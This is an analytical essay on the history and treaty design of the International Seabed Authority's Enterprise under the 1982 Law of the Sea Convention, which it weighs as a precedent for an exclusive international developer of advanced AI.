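# The International Seabed Authority's Enterprise as a precedent for an exclusive international AI developer

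## The seabed, the Enterprise and the question it raises for AI

The Enterprise is the organ of the International Seabed Authority that governments created to mine the deep ocean floor on behalf of every country and sell the minerals to earn money for humanity. The Authority, a treaty body in Kingston, Jamaica, controls mineral activities in "the Area", the seabed and subsoil beyond any state's jurisdiction, which covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans by the Authority's own count. Both bodies come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention). By 2026 the Enterprise had mined nothing. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because some authors want states to set up one international body to develop the most advanced systems, and the Enterprise is a case in which states tried to build an international operator for a new technology.

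### Metal on the ocean floor

The minerals were polymetallic nodules, called manganese nodules in the older literature, which are lumps of metal oxide that lie loose on the sediment of the deep sea. The British *Challenger* expedition discovered them in the 1870s. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, likened them to potatoes in a speech to the UN General Assembly (*First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). He said they measured from half a centimetre to 25 centimetres across, lay at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres, and covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor, in places at 50 kilograms to the square metre. Prospectors have since concentrated on a few regions. Of the 31 exploration contracts that the International Seabed Authority has issued, 17 are for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a band of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

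Manganese and iron make up most of the metal in the nodules, with smaller amounts of copper, nickel and cobalt. Pardo listed maximum contents of 57.1 per cent manganese, 39.5 per cent iron, 2.9 per cent copper, 2.4 per cent nickel and 2.1 per cent cobalt. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because they come from different samples, and an ordinary nodule holds less. Steelmakers need manganese, and nickel and cobalt go into important alloys. Murphy (1979), in *The Politics of Manganese Nodules*, reported that the United States imported all of its manganese and cobalt, 71 per cent of its nickel and 15 per cent of its copper, with more than three-quarters of the cobalt coming from Zaire. The dependence was real, though John Murphy, a congressman campaigning for a national mining law, had reason to emphasise its dangers.

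The excitement of the 1960s came largely from a book that John L. Mero published in 1965. Mero used other scientists' estimates of the tonnage of nodules in the Pacific to calculate how much metal they held, and Pardo read the results to the committee. By his estimate, the nodules held 5.2 billion tons of cobalt, enough for 200,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years' worth on land. The figures for nickel were 150,000 years compared with 100, and for copper 6,000 compared with 40. Mero also thought that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth between $40 and $100.

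The tonnage estimates were based on samples and photographs of the seabed, and the costs were forecasts, since nobody had ever run a mine of this kind. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) quotes a February 1968 report in which UN Secretary-General U Thant accepted that the quantities were enormous. But he added that most people in the business considered the economic potential highly uncertain, and likely to remain so for years, perhaps for a decade or two. Diplomats had this warning well before they began to draft a treaty about who should get the money.

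### From a speech to a treaty

The idea of international ownership predates Pardo, and much of the early thinking was American. In 1965 a committee at a conference called by President Lyndon Johnson proposed a UN agency to allot mining rights. The following year a New York study group, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, went further and proposed a "United Nations Marine Resources Agency" that would own the resources and lease them out. Johnson warned in July 1966 against "a new form of colonial competition among the maritime nations". Pardo then brought the matter before the General Assembly's political committee on 1 November 1967, in a speech that took up two sittings.

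He argued that machines able to work on the deep seabed would soon exist, since one firm was already building a prototype submersible to collect nodules at 4,000 metres. He expected states with such machines to use them to take territory, much as the United States had claimed jurisdiction over the resources of its continental shelf in 1945 once it could exploit them. Their main commercial reason would be to stop depending on foreign suppliers, and they would also have military reasons, because the sea floor could hold missiles or devices for tracking nuclear submarines. Other powers would follow, and an underwater arms race would begin. Meanwhile, large amounts of metal from the nodules would cap prices and shrink the markets of countries that depended on exporting minerals from land.

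Pardo proposed a treaty that would declare the deep seabed a common heritage of mankind, with a special agency to hold it "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". National operators would still do the work, while the agency would regulate and supervise them to make sure they kept to the treaty. He did not want the United Nations to run the agency because, as Nandan and colleagues recount, he thought countries with the technology were unlikely to accept a body in which small states had the same voting power as the United States or the Soviet Union. He said this in 1967, and much of the later dispute was indeed about votes.

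The General Assembly responded in December 1967 by setting up a committee to study the question, without a dissenting vote. Delegates found it harder to agree on anything more definite. Many Western states abstained on a 1968 draft resolution calling for a study of "international machinery", and the Soviet bloc voted against it, arguing that joint ownership would serve only the "international imperialist monopolies".

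In December 1969 the Assembly passed the "moratorium resolution", which declared that until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the resources of the deep seabed, and nobody was to recognize any claim to them. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most of those likely to mine the seabed were on the opposing side. According to Murphy, the industrial states objected because they might have to accept a bad regime in order to mine at all, or else wait indefinitely. The United States also denied that the resolution had any legal force, since the Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states.

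The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) fared much better, with 108 votes in favour, none against and 14 abstentions. The United States voted for it. Its core is the principle of the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that the Convention later adopted and nowhere defines. In the Declaration the principle has a fairly clear content, however:

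- No state, company or person may appropriate any part of the area, and no state may claim sovereignty over it.
- An international regime, which states are to create by a treaty "of a universal character, generally agreed upon", governs all exploration and exploitation.
- Exploitation is for the benefit of mankind as a whole. States share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.
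- The area is open to all states for peaceful purposes only.

Delegates could agree on this because the Declaration left open who would do the mining, mentioning only "appropriate international machinery". Its supporters also disagreed about what law applied in the meantime. The Group of 77, the coalition of developing states, held that the Declaration had closed the seabed to national mining until a regime was in place. The United States held that, until a treaty provided otherwise, mining remained a freedom of the high seas, under the old rule that no state owns the open ocean and all may use it.

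The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which negotiated that treaty, opened in 1973 and dealt with nearly everything to do with the oceans, from the width of territorial waters to fishing and pollution. Seabed mining was the hardest subject. Delegates worked by consensus and put off voting for as long as they could, so a dispute over nodules could hold up the rest, and Murphy thought in 1979 that it might make the whole conference fail. But the conference adopted the Convention in April 1982, with the mining rules in Part XI and two annexes, and opened it for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, that December. The United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom rejected it, mainly because of the mining rules, and most industrialized states stayed out until a 1994 agreement changed those rules. According to the overview in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation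 of Part XI*, the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, a year after the sixtieth state had joined.

### The Authority's organs

Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority, which has 172 members: 171 states and the European Union. All of them sit in the Assembly, the supreme body, which sets general policy. The Council has 36 members and makes most of the decisions that matter to a miner, including whether to approve contracts. It first seeks consensus. If that fails, most questions of substance need a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any one of the Council's chambers (groups of states with a common interest) can block the decision. The Secretariat, under a Secretary-General, does the daily work. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, examines applications before the Council rules on them.

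Nandan and colleagues, who include a former Secretary-General and a former legal adviser of the Authority, describe the Enterprise as the "operational arm", which "may carry out activities in the Area". The other organs make rules, apply them or advise, while the Enterprise is meant to do business. The word "may" permits the Enterprise to mine without excluding anyone else.

### Control, operation and monopoly

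Discussions of the Authority often confuse exclusive control, operation and monopoly. A city's taxis illustrate the difference. The city has exclusive control if nobody may drive a taxi without its licence. If it also runs its own cabs, it is an operator. Its cab company has a monopoly only if the city refuses to license anyone else.

The Convention gave the Authority exclusive control over the Area, meaning that nobody may explore or mine there without the Authority's approval. It also gave the Authority an international operator, the Enterprise, which belongs to the member states jointly and would do the mining itself. But it never gave the Enterprise a monopoly, which would have shut every state and company out of mining.

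This was a compromise between positions that had been far apart since the early 1970s. Some industrialized states wanted national companies, private or state-owned, to be the only operators, under an authority that did little more than issue licences. The Group of 77 wanted the Authority to conduct all mining through the Enterprise, perhaps with joint-venture partners, which would have given the Enterprise an effective monopoly. The conference settled on the "parallel system", in which the Enterprise and outside contractors would both mine under the Authority's control. So far, only contractors have participated. The International Seabed Authority has contracts with 21 of them, all for exploration, and has approved no commercial mining by anyone.

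Officials of the Authority often refer to its "exclusive mandate", by which they mean the exclusive right to decide who mines, not an exclusive right to mine. Pardo's agency would also have decided who mines, but it would have had no mining arm, so the Enterprise was an addition to his scheme, and it was contested.

### Why the case matters for AI

Some authors propose that several states should found one international body and allow it alone to develop AI beyond an agreed threshold of capability. Such an exclusive international AI developer would combine all three arrangements: control over who may do the work, an operator to do it, and a monopoly for that operator. The Enterprise had no monopoly, so it is a precedent for only part of the proposal. A pessimist can argue that if powerful states refused an international operator that merely competed with their own companies, they would be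 unlikely to accept one that replaced them. This argument has some force, but it depends on why those states refused and on whether their refusal kept the Enterprise from mining. The Enterprise's failure alone does not make either clear.

The value of the precedent depends on three questions. The first is what stopped the Enterprise. If the treaty's terms drove away the states and firms with the money and technology, the designers of an AI body should worry about repeating the mistake. If nodule mining was never profitable for anyone, the failure is much weaker evidence about international operators. The second is whether such a regime can retain states that are able to do the work alone. The United States had the technology and never joined the Convention, and an exclusive AI developer would need precisely the countries that could most easily manage without it. The third is whether sharing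 the proceeds requires an international operator at all. President Nixon proposed in 1970 that miners pay substantial royalties, to be used especially for economic aid to developing countries. If royalties would be enough, the case for an international operator has to rest on something other than fair distribution.

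## The case for an international operator

Most developing states rejected the licensing plans that industrialized states proposed from 1970, even though miners would have paid for access to the seabed. The International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002), a collection of drafts and speeches from 1969 onwards, records their reasons at length. These reasons concern power over the new industry at least as much as income from it.

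### Why royalties were not enough

The argument for an international operator began with ownership. If the nodules were the common heritage of mankind, then mankind owned them and should mine them itself. Mexico's delegate complained in 1971 that licensing would turn mankind into a "mere spectator" of the mining. At the conference's 1974 session in Caracas, Mexico added that a licence made the miner the owner of whatever it brought up, so the Authority would have no metal to sell and would lose its main source of income. Mexico preferred joint ventures in which the Authority would contribute the nodules and stay in control, while its partner would provide the money and machinery.

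Owning a resource does not oblige the owner to exploit it directly. In a 1969 study, two years before anyone proposed the Enterprise, the UN Secretary-General wrote that the common heritage idea was compatible with various institutional arrangements and need not mean sole rights for an international body. Developing states replied from experience. Tanzania's delegate said that wealth had gone back to its owners only where they controlled the means of production, and that outside companies must not decide the fate of the common heritage as they had ruled the economies of developing countries. Chile's delegate feared that very large firms would use licences to sway mineral markets and prices. Their concern was that an owner may be too weak to control the companies it licenses, which is a stronger argument for an international operator than ownership alone.

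A weak Authority that relied on fees would also struggle to find out what miners earned, because without a mine of its own it would have little to compare with the output and costs they reported. Delegates mostly discussed this as a matter of control, but they also worried about where the money would go. El Salvador's delegate wanted a jointly owned enterprise partly to stop excessive salaries from using up the profits. Peru's delegate pointed out that under the licensing drafts, royalties would first pay for administration, research and other expenses, and developing countries would get what was left.

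Under a 1975 draft treaty, contractors would recover their costs from the proceeds before dividing the rest with the Authority, so overstating costs would reduce the Authority's share. An Enterprise with its own ships would have known what mining cost. But inspectors and auditors could have done some of the work of checking contractors' costs, and even the American licensing draft of 1970 allowed the Authority to inspect licensed operations.

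The developing states also expected licensing to leave them without the technology. Only a few countries had firms that could build the equipment, and the right to apply for a site was worth little to a state that could not mine it. Zambia's delegate said in 1971 that landlocked and developing states should not lose their share because they lacked skilled people, capital and transport. He wanted the international body to mine on their behalf. Others wanted it to train their engineers and to put processing plants in their countries. Japan's delegate thought a monopoly would have the opposite effect. He said experts from the developed countries would end up running it, while other states would learn the business only by mining for themselves, alone or with an advanced partner.

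Countries that depended on metal exports had a more immediate worry. Ranganathan notes in *Ocean Floor Grab* that the prospect of seabed mining has repeatedly alarmed land-based producers of cobalt, nickel and manganese, many of them in developing states, and that these states pressed for limits on seabed output during the negotiations. Chile wanted the new body to regulate production to keep prices stable, and Kuwait wanted a ceiling on any mineral already in surplus. Ghana's delegate said that direct mining by the Authority was the only way to regulate production and marketing properly. According to Smith (1981) in *Law of the Treaty*, Canada, a major nickel exporter, sided with the developing states on this point.

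The danger may have been smaller than they feared. Smith quotes an economist, Pontecorvo, who in 1974 expected demand to grow faster than ocean output, so that any effect on prices over the following decade would be modest. Price protection was also an odd reason to want an operator, because an authority that only issues licences can cap output too, and an Enterprise that depended on metal sales for its income would have an incentive to sell a lot. In 1975 Trinidad and Tobago's delegate proposed a separate planning unit as a counterweight, since the Enterprise might be tempted to maximize its returns.

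These demands belonged to a larger programme, the New International Economic Order, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in May 1974, a few weeks before the Caracas session. Smith describes its aim as redistributing the world's wealth and technology in favour of developing nations, and says an agreement to share seabed profits counted as a major step towards it. The seabed was a convenient place to start because nobody was mining it yet, so a new order there would not take mines away from anyone. Peru's delegate told the Caracas meeting that the industrialized powers found an operating Authority hard to accept because it would end the existing division of labour between developed and developing countries.

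Murphy, an opponent, thought the Group of 77 saw the nodules mainly as a vast new source of wealth and wanted to bind developed countries to a regime before their companies could begin commercial mining. A poor country could reasonably want both the money and the change in the rules.

### The plan for a sole operator

The industrialized states published their plans first. In 1970 the United States proposed an International Seabed Resource Authority that would license all mining. Britain wanted the international body to issue licences only to states, which would sub-license companies under their own laws. France proposed a looser scheme still for nodules, in which a miner would register its area with an international organization but gain no exclusive right to it.

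The Enterprise first appeared in 1971, in a working paper of 45 articles from thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states, including Chile, Jamaica, Mexico and Peru. Under article 15, the Authority "shall itself undertake exploration and exploitation activities in the Area". The Authority could hire contractors or form joint ventures, but it could not grant licences. Article 33 made the Enterprise the organ for all technical, industrial and commercial work.

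The sponsors had thought much less about how this organ would work. Article 35, on its structure and functions, was a heading in brackets with nothing under it. By 1973 a committee draft had added a seven-member governing board, but its clause on the Enterprise's budget was also blank.

Opinion was already leaning towards a strong body. In 1971, Iran's delegate counted more than 31 states in favour of comprehensive machinery, against about 13 for a regulatory body and 12 for a licensing one. Opinion then moved further in that direction. Tanzania's draft of March 1971 had allowed the Authority and others to mine side by side, but in Caracas its delegate said Tanzania now wanted only the Authority to mine.

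The Group of 77 put this position into treaty language in August 1974. Its version of draft article 9, on who may exploit the Area, required all exploration, exploitation and related scientific research to be "conducted directly by the Authority". The Authority could "confer certain tasks" on others, but only under arrangements that kept it in direct and effective control at all times. A company could therefore work for the Authority but had no right to mine on its own account. Because it gave the Authority a monopoly, this draft is a closer parallel to an exclusive international AI developer than the treaty that followed.

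The monopoly existed only in drafts, and each official draft weakened it. In May 1975 the chairman of the conference's seabed committee circulated an informal text that kept the rule that the Authority would run mining itself, but obliged it to open some sites early to joint ventures with states and companies so that mining could begin as soon as possible. His revision of May 1976 made it a general rule that states and companies could mine alongside the Authority, as long as they worked "in association with" it and under its control.

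Neither side was satisfied. That August, delegates in New York put forward three rival papers, which the International Seabed Authority summarizes from the report of the workshop that discussed them:

- Workshop Paper No. 1 restored the monopoly. The Authority would conduct all mining through the Enterprise, or through partners that it chose, and its sponsors rejected a parallel system.
- Workshop Paper No. 2 let both states and the Authority mine, with the Authority's share of the seabed no larger than the states' share. Its supporters argued that states are the legal representatives of mankind, and that any workable scheme had to respect the interests of the socialist countries.
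- Workshop Paper No. 3, which a number of developed countries supported, opened the Area to the Enterprise, states and companies alike. A qualified applicant without a rival for the site would receive a contract within 90 days, and the Authority could not refuse if the application met the conditions.

Much of the disagreement was about this power to refuse. A company would hesitate to spend years surveying a site if a political body could then turn it down. But an authority that had to accept every qualified applicant would closely resemble the licensing office that the Group of 77 had been resisting since 1971.

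### Kissinger's offer

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed a trade during the 1976 session. Paul Engo, the chairman of the seabed committee, set out its terms in his report of 6 September. The United States would agree to a means of financing the Enterprise that let it start mining at the same time, or nearly the same time, as states and companies. It would also accept treaty provisions on technology transfer, so that the lead of certain industrial states would shrink over time. In return, the treaty had to guarantee that states and private firms could mine alongside the Enterprise permanently. Kissinger also suggested conferences to review the system, perhaps every twenty-five years.

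The industrialized states would mainly gain secure access, because their companies would no longer depend on an invitation from a body in which developing countries had most of the votes. A deal on nodules would also help save the rest of the treaty. According to Smith, the major powers wanted the treaty to guarantee passage for their ships and set definite limits on how far out coastal states could claim territorial waters.

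Kissinger's offer would give the developing states an operator with money and machines if they gave up its monopoly. They had enough votes to write a monopoly into a draft treaty, but they could not equip the operator themselves. Peru's delegate had accepted as much in 1974, when he said that the Authority would lack the means only if the countries that possessed them refused to supply them.

The promised review was weaker than it seemed. Engo welcomed it but pointed out that the parallel system would continue if the conference could not agree on a new one. He added that the lifetime and availability of the valuable mine sites could matter, and after twenty-five years companies might well have taken the best of them. Nigeria's Attorney-General, Dan Ibekwe, suggested a different compromise in which all mining would be done through joint ventures. This would have avoided making the Enterprise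 compete with private firms, but the negotiators built on Kissinger's proposal.

They spent much of 1977 turning the exchange into draft articles. The July 1977 composite text provided for a special fund to pay for the Enterprise's first mine site and referred repeatedly to its need for technology. Engo thought that quickly creating a viable Enterprise was perhaps the most important factor in the new compromise. The conference settled the exact terms later, including the sites to be reserved for the Enterprise.

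Smith, who calls the result the "parallel or twin track system", writes that the developing nations convinced the developed countries to provide the finance and technology. Engo's report suggests a somewhat different balance of influence, because the United States made the offer and attached a firm condition to it. The Enterprise therefore needed help to start from the states that had least wanted it. If they withdrew from the bargain, the Enterprise would lose its money and equipment, while their companies would still have the technology to mine.

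### Doubts about the Enterprise as a business

The trade also assumed that the Enterprise could compete with mining companies, which some of its supporters did not believe. Peru's delegate told the Caracas session that the Authority would obviously not survive competition from licensed firms. He was arguing for a monopoly, but once that idea was dropped, his claim implied that the Enterprise would fail. The report on the 1976 workshop includes a similar, unattributed warning that no compromise could rest on a parallel system that treated the Enterprise like any other applicant. On this view, the Enterprise would need privileges that its competitors would have to accept.

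Other delegates doubted that an international operator would do well even without competitors. Nigeria's delegate thought in 1974 that a sole operator would delay effective mining for many years. Japan's delegate predicted a costly bureaucracy that would reduce the profits. Poland's delegate warned that powerful companies might dictate their terms to an organization that had no other way to mine, and the Soviet delegate said that private firms would work for it only if it guaranteed their profits. These states had their own interests, but the Polish and Soviet delegates identified a real weakness, since an Enterprise with no technology would depend on the firms that the Group of 77 wanted to control.

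Nigeria proposed a cautious solution, which Poland's delegate called constructive. The Authority would begin by issuing licences, save the fees and its share of the profits, and start mining once it could afford to. Governments would have learned whether nodule mining was profitable before paying for an operator. The plan would also have given companies a long head start, the outcome the Group of 77 most wanted to prevent.

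Nobody had settled how to pay for the Enterprise when Kissinger made his offer. The Secretary-General's 1969 study had suggested that an operating agency might need perhaps around $100 million to start. In September 1976 his successor gave the committee a paper on ways to finance the Enterprise, but the delegates ran out of time to discuss it. Engo insisted that the Enterprise must not depend purely on the generosity of willing states and should pay its own way as soon as possible. The Enterprise could support itself only if nodule mining made a profit.

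## How the Enterprise was to work under the 1982 Convention

By 1982 the conference had turned the bargain that grew out of Kissinger's offer into detailed rules. Nandan and colleagues note that Part XI has to be read together with Annex III, on the conditions for mining, and Annex IV, the Enterprise's statute. Article 153 of the Convention established the parallel system. Article 170 gave the Enterprise the tasks of mining, transporting, processing and selling the minerals, so it was meant to be a complete metals business.

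### From survey to contract

A company that wanted to mine nodules could start by prospecting. It only had to give the Authority a written promise to follow the rules and notice of where it would search. Prospecting gave it no rights, and rivals could search the same area. To explore or mine a site of its own, the company needed a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state that was party to the Convention and to which it had ties. The sponsoring state would vouch for the company and supervise it.

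Article 8 of Annex III then required the company to survey twice as much seabed as it needed, because each application had to cover an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The company divided the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gave the Authority all its data on both, including maps, samples, and the abundance and metal content of the nodules. Within 45 days, the Authority chose one part as the reserved area, open only to the Enterprise or developing states, and the company kept the other.

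Parents use the same method when they have one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece. The company had good reason to divide the area fairly, because it would probably lose the best nodules if it put them all on one side of the line. The method works less well if the company knows something that the Authority does not. The Authority could take another 45 days to consult an independent expert, but only on whether the company had submitted all the required data.

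Next, the application went to the Legal and Technical Commission and then to the Council. The contractors did well on the disputed power to refuse qualified applicants. The Authority had to approve any plan that met the published requirements, with three exceptions:

- Another approved or earlier application already covered some of the same seabed.
- The Council had closed the area because of a risk of serious harm to the marine environment.
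- The sponsoring state already had too much of the seabed. One of the limits was 30 per cent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the new site, or 120,000 square kilometres.

The voting procedure also favoured the applicant. If the Commission recommended approval, the plan passed automatically unless a Council member objected within 14 days that it broke the rules. An objection led to conciliation. If that failed, the plan still passed unless every Council member other than the applicant's sponsor agreed to reject it, so one friendly government could save an application. Without the Commission's recommendation, the applicant needed three-quarters of the votes.

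A successful applicant received the exclusive right to explore and mine its half, a contract that the Authority could not change or cancel at will, and ownership of the nodules once it had brought them up. *The Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters* (Molitor 1987), a law note that criticized the American refusal to sign, explains that investors would be reluctant to fund mining without secure rights, because a seabed miner, unlike a fishing ship, has to keep others off its site.

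The Enterprise faced fewer requirements than other applicants. It needed no sponsor, did not have to give up half of any site, and could apply for any part of the Area. It did have to show that it had the money and skill to carry out its plan, which then went through the same approval procedure as theirs. It also had first refusal on every reserved area, the half of a site that a contractor had given up. It had no deadline for deciding unless a developing state asked for the site, and then it had to decide within a reasonable time. It could bring in that state or a mining company as a partner. Each contractor would thus give the Enterprise a surveyed mine site free of charge, and the Enterprise would acquire sites as fast as all its competitors combined.

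### A ceiling on nickel

Before a company with a contract could mine commercially, it also needed a production authorization under article 151, which it could normally seek no more than five years before it planned to start. The authorization requirement was meant to protect mines on land, and the Authority had to refuse an application if the new mine would take total seabed output above a ceiling. The ceiling was set in tonnes of nickel, but it also limited copper, cobalt and manganese, because a miner could recover only as much of these metals as came up with its permitted nickel.

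The ceiling depended on how fast the world's use of nickel was growing. The Authority would fit a trend line to the latest 15 years of consumption and add two amounts:

1. All the growth in the five years before commercial mining began.
2. 60 per cent of the growth after that.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that mining was to start in 1990, and that the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel in 1984, with consumption rising by 3 per cent a year. By 1989 consumption would be about 811,500 tonnes, so the first amount, the growth since 1984, is 111,500 tonnes. Consumption would grow by another 24,300 tonnes in 1990, and 60 per cent of that is 14,600. Seabed miners could therefore produce up to about 126,000 tonnes of nickel in 1990.

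The Convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise's initial production, or 30 per cent in the example. The other 88,000 tonnes would be slightly too little for two more mines of the largest permitted size, 46,500 tonnes a year each, so applicants would have to compete for authorizations. The Authority would favour those most likely to perform, those that would bring it money soonest, and those that had already invested most. But if miners were working fewer reserved areas than ordinary ones, applications for reserved areas would take priority, which would also help the Enterprise.

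The reservation would have been worth much more in a slow market. The formula assumed that consumption grew by at least 3 per cent a year, but the ceiling could never exceed the actual growth on the trend line since the year before the five-year run-up began. With growth of 1 per cent in the same example, the ceiling for 1990 would have been about 43,000 tonnes. The Enterprise's share would have left 5,000 tonnes for everyone else, about a ninth of the largest permitted mine. The arithmetic alone would have brought the Enterprise close to the monopoly that the Group of 77 had given up. With no growth, neither the Enterprise nor anyone else could have mined.

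These controls would begin five years before the first commercial mining and last at most 25 years, covering about the first two decades of production. They would end sooner if producers and consumers reached a suitable commodity agreement or if the Review Conference finished its work. The Assembly was to set up compensation or other assistance for developing countries that lost export earnings despite the ceiling.

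### Technology on commercial terms

The Enterprise would also need machinery, so article 5 of Annex III required every contractor to sell or license its mining technology to the Enterprise if the Authority asked. "Technology" meant specialized equipment and know-how, including manuals, designs, training and technical advice, as well as the legal right to use them.

The contractor could charge for all this, but the Convention required "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". The Enterprise could invoke the duty only if it had failed to find equally good technology on such terms on the open market. If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could take the dispute to binding commercial arbitration. A contractor that lost had 45 days to make a better offer before the Authority could fine it or suspend or end its contract.

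Much of the equipment might belong to other firms, and the duty covered that too. Before using a supplier's technology that was not generally on sale, a contractor had to obtain the supplier's written assurance that it would also license the technology to the Enterprise. A supplier with a valuable secret might therefore prefer not to sell to seabed miners at all.

The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A contractor that signed early therefore could not know when its duty would end, and if the Enterprise never produced anything, the duty would never end. Developing states that took over a reserved area could make the same demands of the contractor that had surveyed it, provided that the Enterprise had not already asked that contractor for technology.

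The duty probably did not extend to the processing plant on land, because it covered technology used for "activities in the Area", and article 170 lists processing separately from these. The Enterprise had a weaker remedy for obtaining the technology to extract the metals, an essential part of the business. If it could not obtain suitable technology for mining and processing, the Council or the Assembly could call together the member states that had access to it. These states had to take "effective measures" to make it available on commercial terms, each as far as its own legal system allowed.

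### Paying for the first mine

The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* entitled the Enterprise to enough money to explore and exploit one mine site, process and sell the metals, and cover its first administrative costs. A Preparatory Commission, which governments set up to plan for the Authority, was to work out the amount. All member states would contribute in the same proportions as they did to the UN's regular budget, to which rich countries pay much more than poor ones.

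The members would provide half of the money as long-term, interest-free loans. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and the members would guarantee that debt by promising to pay the lenders if the Enterprise could not.

Suppose the first mine cost $1 billion. Members would lend $500 million, and the Enterprise would borrow $500 million from banks or investors. A state assessed at 25 per cent, the American rate at the time, would lend $125 million and guarantee $125 million of the Enterprise's borrowing. A very poor state assessed at 0.01 per cent would lend $50,000 and guarantee the same amount.

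The guarantee would cost nothing unless the Enterprise defaulted. If it failed to repay $200 million, the state assessed at 25 per cent would owe the lenders $50 million. The loan was a more certain expense, because each member had to deposit promissory notes for its full share soon after joining, and the Enterprise would cash them as it needed the money. It would repay the commercial lenders before the states, so the states' half of the lending was riskier. At a market interest rate of 10 per cent, $500 million in interest-free loans would save the Enterprise $50 million a year, an advantage none of its competitors had.

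Estimates of the cost varied widely. In 1969 the UN Secretary-General had suggested $100 million. At that figure, the state assessed at 25 per cent would have lent $12.5 million and guaranteed another $12.5 million. By 1987 Molitor was writing of investors risking billions of dollars on seabed projects. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Secretary-General's was a guess at the starting capital of an agency that nobody had designed. But the treaty fixed each state's share of the cost and left the total open, so governments had to decide whether to join without knowing how much they would owe.

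The funding also depended heavily on which states joined. If a state assessed at 25 per cent stayed out, the $1 billion plan would lack $125 million in loans and the same amount in guarantees. Under the statute, the Assembly was to deal with any shortfall by consensus, so any member could refuse to pay more. The Enterprise could accept voluntary contributions and take out other loans with the Council's approval, but lenders would probably want guarantees from the states most likely to stay out.

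### Exemptions and immunities

Contractors had to pay the Authority fees and a share of their proceeds. The Enterprise would eventually make the same payments or their equivalent, but the Assembly had to exempt it until it could support itself, for up to ten years after it began commercial production. The Enterprise would also keep all its profits during this period, so the Authority might have waited ten years after production began for any income from it. After that, the Assembly would decide how much the Enterprise could hold in reserve, and the rest would go to the Authority, which could distribute the money among states.

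Smith describes this exemption as freedom from taxes owed to the Authority. The exemption did not cover ordinary national taxes, which the statute left the Enterprise to negotiate with the countries where it had offices and plants. Governments could give the Enterprise special incentives without offering them to other firms. They could not expropriate its property or impose discriminatory restrictions on it, and creditors could not seize its assets before a final court judgment.

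In other respects the statute treated the Enterprise like an ordinary company. It had to follow "sound commercial principles" and obey local law, and people could sue it in countries where it did business. It could not give customers non-commercial discounts. When buying equipment, it had to invite bids and take the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. It could prefer suppliers from developing countries only if the best bids were equally good.

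### Who would run the Enterprise

A Governing Board of 15 members would direct the Enterprise's operations and decide by majority vote. The Assembly would elect the members for four years from candidates the Council recommended, taking fair geographical distribution into account. Members would act as individuals and take no instructions from governments. A Director-General, elected by the Assembly for up to five years, would run the Enterprise day to day and answer to the Board.

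Two political bodies had authority over the Board. The Assembly, where every member state had one vote, set general policies, and the Council could issue directives. The Enterprise's statute gave it autonomy in its operations, but only "subject to" these policies and directives. The Board would probably have had to comply with a Council directive even if it thought the directive commercially foolish.

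Control of the Council was therefore important. Half of its 36 seats went to states chosen for geographical balance. The other 18 went to four major consumers of the minerals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, four exporters, and six developing states with special interests, such as landlocked countries. Each member had one vote. The majority required depended on the subject, as the following table shows for a vote by all 36 members.

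| Decision of the Council | Rule in 1982 | Votes needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to the Enterprise | Two-thirds | 13 |
| Candidates for its Board, its total borrowing, the choice between rival applicants for production authorizations | Three-quarters | 10 |
| Mining regulations, rules for sharing the benefits, amendments to Part XI | Consensus | 1 |

No group of states had its own veto, because the 1994 Agreement created the chambers that can now block a decision. The consumers and investors together had eight seats, at least two of which had to go to Eastern European socialist states. The Western members among them could not block a directive without support from other Council members, which became one of the industrialized states' objections. They were much better protected on the regulations, because a single formal objection could prevent adoption if conciliation failed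 to resolve it.

The Council would also supervise the companies that competed with the Enterprise. The Convention dealt with this conflict of interest partly through the rules that made it hard to reject an application. It also barred the Authority from passing a contractor's confidential data to the Enterprise, except data on the reserved areas, and kept the Authority's money and legal liabilities separate from the Enterprise's. But the bodies that directed the Enterprise could still set the terms on which its rivals worked, within the limits of the treaty.

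### The Review Conference

Engo had seen that a deadlock in the reviews Kissinger proposed would leave the parallel system in place. Article 155 closed that gap. It required the Assembly to convene a Review Conference fifteen years after commercial mining began, to consider whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, whether miners had worked the reserved areas as effectively as the others, and whether anyone had monopolized the seabed.

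The conference would try to reach consensus for five years. If it failed, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments to the mining system during the following year. Twelve months after three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every member, including those that had voted against them. Existing contracts would keep their protection, so the changes would mainly affect companies that had not yet signed one.

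It is less clear whether the conference could have given the Enterprise the monopoly that the Group of 77 originally wanted. Article 155 required the conference to preserve the common heritage principle and an Authority that would "organize, conduct and control" mining, and a sole operator is compatible with both. But the conference also had to maintain "the prevention of monopolization of activities in the Area". Elsewhere the Convention uses similar language about a single state taking too much of the seabed, so a majority could have argued that the phrase did not apply to the Enterprise. A company planning a mine for the next century could not have ruled out an Enterprise monopoly. The fifteen years never began, because nobody has yet started commercial mining.

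### Pioneer investors

Some companies and governments had spent heavily on nodules before there was a treaty. According to Smith, international mining consortia had formed by 1981 and were ready to begin operations. They could not apply to an Authority that did not yet exist, and they feared losing the sites they had found. The conference responded with Resolution II, which accompanied the Convention. Nandan and colleagues consider it an important part of the package on seabed mining.

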